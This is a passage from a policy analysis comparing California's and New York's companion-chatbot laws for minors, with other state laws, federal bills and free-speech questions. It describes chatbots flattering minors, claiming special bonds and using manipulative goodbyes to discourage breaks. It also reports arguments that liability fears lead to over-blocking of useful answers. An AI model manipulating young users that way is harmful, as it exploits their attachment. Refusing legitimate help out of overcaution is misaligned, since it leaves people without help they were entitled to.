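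| She returns to yesterday's quarrel with her sister | The chatbot does not remember it unless a parent has turned memory on | The chatbot may not use what she said, whatever her parents want |
| She asks which of her two poems it likes better | It may choose one, without excessive praise | It may compare them but not give a personal opinion |
| She asks whether it is her friend | It may not claim a special bond with her | It may not claim any personal relationship |
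| She wants to talk for three hours | She must stop after two, with a break after the first, unless a parent changes the limits | The law sets no time limit |
| She writes that she will hurt herself tonight | The company must refer her to a crisis service, and alert a linked parent or connect her to a crisis line | The chatbot may not encourage her, and a separate 2025 law requires crisis referrals from AI companions |
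| The company breaks the rules and she is harmed | Prosecutors, she or her parents can sue | The attorney general can sue |

In California, a minor can use a chatbot that acts like a friend, but its memory is limited and it must end the conversation after two hours. The chatbot available to her in New York is closer to a reference tool, though she can use it all night. New York's law is easier for outsiders to test, because a few messages from a minor's test account can show whether a chatbot gives opinions. Finding out whether a company took "reasonable measures" usually requires its internal records.

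### The other state laws

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer suicidal users to help. They differ more in how they treat minors.

| Law | Who has to know the user's age | Examples of what it bars for minors | Who enforces it |
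|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (rules for minors end in 2026) | Nobody, but duties follow if the company knows | Sexually explicit images | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | The company, unless it protects everyone | Romance, excessive praise, discouraging breaks | Prosecutors and harmed minors |
| New York, S 9051 | The company, before it offers a barred feature | Opinions, flattery, claimed relationships | Attorney general |
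| Colorado | The company, by commercially reasonable methods | Rewards at unpredictable intervals | Attorney general, who has proposed detailed rules |

Most of the other laws protect a minor only when the company knows, or has reason to know, the minor's age. Georgia requires companies to estimate users' ages, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

Connecticut's test is the strictest. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Most states require the company to take reasonable measures, whereas Connecticut's test depends on what the chatbot could do despite them. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can occasionally produce almost anything. If it fails on one dangerous request in 10,000 and minors send a million such requests,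 the company can foresee about 100 failures. Read literally, the test would keep minors off nearly every companion chatbot, although a court might require more than a remote possibility of harm.

In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill with a similar test, because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected, but its framework became the starting point for SB 1119.

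### Bills in Congress

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Its supporters describe it as a federal minimum that states may exceed, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger laws.

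The House left out the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms design their products with children's safety in mind. The Senate passed that bill 91 to 3 in 2024 but had not advanced it in the current Congress when the House voted.

Senators have also introduced several chatbot bills. Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would require every user of an AI companion to verify their age and would bar minors from using one. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act would let parents control time limits, privacy settings and notifications. None of these bills has become law, and any not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

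The question of whether federal law should override state laws has held up much of this legislation. A June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). That month the White House offered to back federal online safety laws and age verification in return for an override (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A September draft combines an override with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether such a bill would cancel SB 1119 or S 9051 depends on its wording. A law about how chatbots treat minors might survive an override limited to AI development.

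### Exclusion, a duty of care, or parental control

Supporters of banning minors from companion chatbots argue that the relationship itself may be harmful, even if the replies are polite. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) distinguishes three layers of harm: missing safeguards, addictive design, and disruption of children's social skills. Most laws address only the first. Companies must prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, and supporters of a ban think a product that might change how a 13-year-old learns to make friends should meet a similar standard. The Washington Examiner's *Ban AI chatbots for children* adds that lawmakers waited too long to act on social media.

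Exclusion is also simpler to enforce than 14 rules about tone, because nobody has to judge each reply. Character.AI adopted it after its special model for minors failed an outside test. But a ban doesn't protect minors whom the age check misses, and it takes the chatbot away from teenagers it helps. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) points out that bans often cover general assistants, which many teenagers use for homework.

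A duty of care would let minors stay but make companies prevent harm they could reasonably foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to combine this duty with safety tests whose results are public. The best argument for a duty of care is that lists of forbidden behaviour go out of date. YouTube's rules on disguising AI videos as real did not cover a six-legged cartoon horse, and nobody writing a chatbot law today can list every feature companies will invent by 2030. The company usually learns of a new risk first, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible for acting. The group argues that voluntary promises are a weak substitute because companies can quietly drop them.

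The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) that a duty of care is too vague. In its view, a company that cannot tell what counts as harm will block anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including useful answers about eating disorders or sexuality. A teenager with no therapist nearby could then lose the only help she was willing to ask for. Supporters of a duty of care can reply that negligence law has long required companies to act reasonably without listing every mistake. Still, over-blocking is a real risk, and a good duty of care would also count wrongful refusals as failures.

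Ambrose argues more broadly that lawmakers are copying social media rules that never worked, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. She wants device makers to offer a "child flag" instead, which parents could turn on once per device. Websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and other users would not have to prove their age. She also supports better parental controls, crisis protocols, disclosure of paid content and more research. Families differ, and a time limit that helps one child may cut another off from something valuable.

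The record supports part of this claim, since most Australian under-16s with social media accounts kept at least one after the ban. But platforms had often not checked these users' ages, so the early results are better evidence of weak enforcement than of a bad rule. Some rules copied from social media may also work better on chatbots, because a chatbot company controls the model that writes the replies.

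Ambrose's preferred tools resemble YouTube's parental controls, which did little for the many children who watched the main site on a parent's account. An optional flag would protect only the children whose parents know about it. California's law keeps parents in charge but makes the safer setting the default, which seems better for families who never change the settings.

### Free speech and privacy

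The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's law. A ban on opinions, flattery and emotional questions restricts a chatbot's writing based on content, and minors have a right to receive speech too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that interactive media deserve less protection.

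Age checks also restrict adults. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the GUARD Act would violate adults' First Amendment rights by making them identify themselves before using tools like ChatGPT. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the CHATBOT Act's requirement of parental permission for older teenagers. It argues that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and that companies would have to verify that the adult giving permission is her parent.

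Supporters of these laws can point to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling most strongly supports rules on sexual material, which states may already keep from minors. It gives much less support for requiring age checks before a chatbot can express a personal preference, such as which poem it likes better.

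California's risk assessments could also be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of another California law that made companies report on the risk that children would see harmful material online, finding that it probably compelled speech. SB 1119 makes companies assess harm from their own products, not from other people's posts, and that difference may be enough for the requirement to survive.

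The best general reply is that the laws regulate a product's design. Judge Conway took this approach in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, but only at an early stage and only for defects separate from the ideas its characters expressed. Default limits on memory, notifications and time are easy to defend as rules about design. A rule against claiming to be human also has a good chance of surviving, since it targets deception. Bans on opinions and praise are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Both laws let a court strike down one provision and keep the rest, so New York could lose its ban on opinions and keep the one on encouraging self-harm. No court appears to have ruled on either law yet.

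Both states have answered some of the privacy criticism. California's device signal reveals only an age bracket, and New York requires companies to offer an alternative to government documents and to delete age-check data promptly. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as minors will still have to prove their age, as they do on YouTube.

### Which provisions have evidence behind them

The default settings in California's SB 1119 protect minors even if their parents do nothing. This addresses a failure of YouTube Kids, whose safest version helped only families who turned it on. Both states also require companies to determine users' ages, which addresses the main weakness in Australia, where platforms often did not ask, but does not solve the problem of shared devices.

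Another documented gap is the lack of published error rates for YouTube's checks on videos and users' ages. California's audits could reveal such figures for chatbots to the state, though the law does not require companies to publish them. The law also requires companies to accept reports from outsiders about risks to minors. This may have only a modest effect, since YouTube usually removed little beyond what journalists reported.

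Experiments on manipulative goodbyes support the rule against discouraging breaks, though only adults took part in them. There is much less evidence for the limits on memory. Memory plausibly deepens attachment, but no study has tested whether a chatbot that forgets makes teenagers less dependent, and nothing suggests that 12 hours is the right cut-off. The two-hour limit is also a guess. No one knows whether teenagers are better off with a chatbot that expresses no opinions and never asks how they feel. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some of them may find a colder chatbot less useful, and others may turn to a person instead.

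New York's rules begin six months before most of California's, and companies may at first apply them only in New York. Researchers could use this gap to study the rules' effects by surveying teenagers in both states before January and again in June about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. They could also use test accounts to check whether the chatbots had changed.
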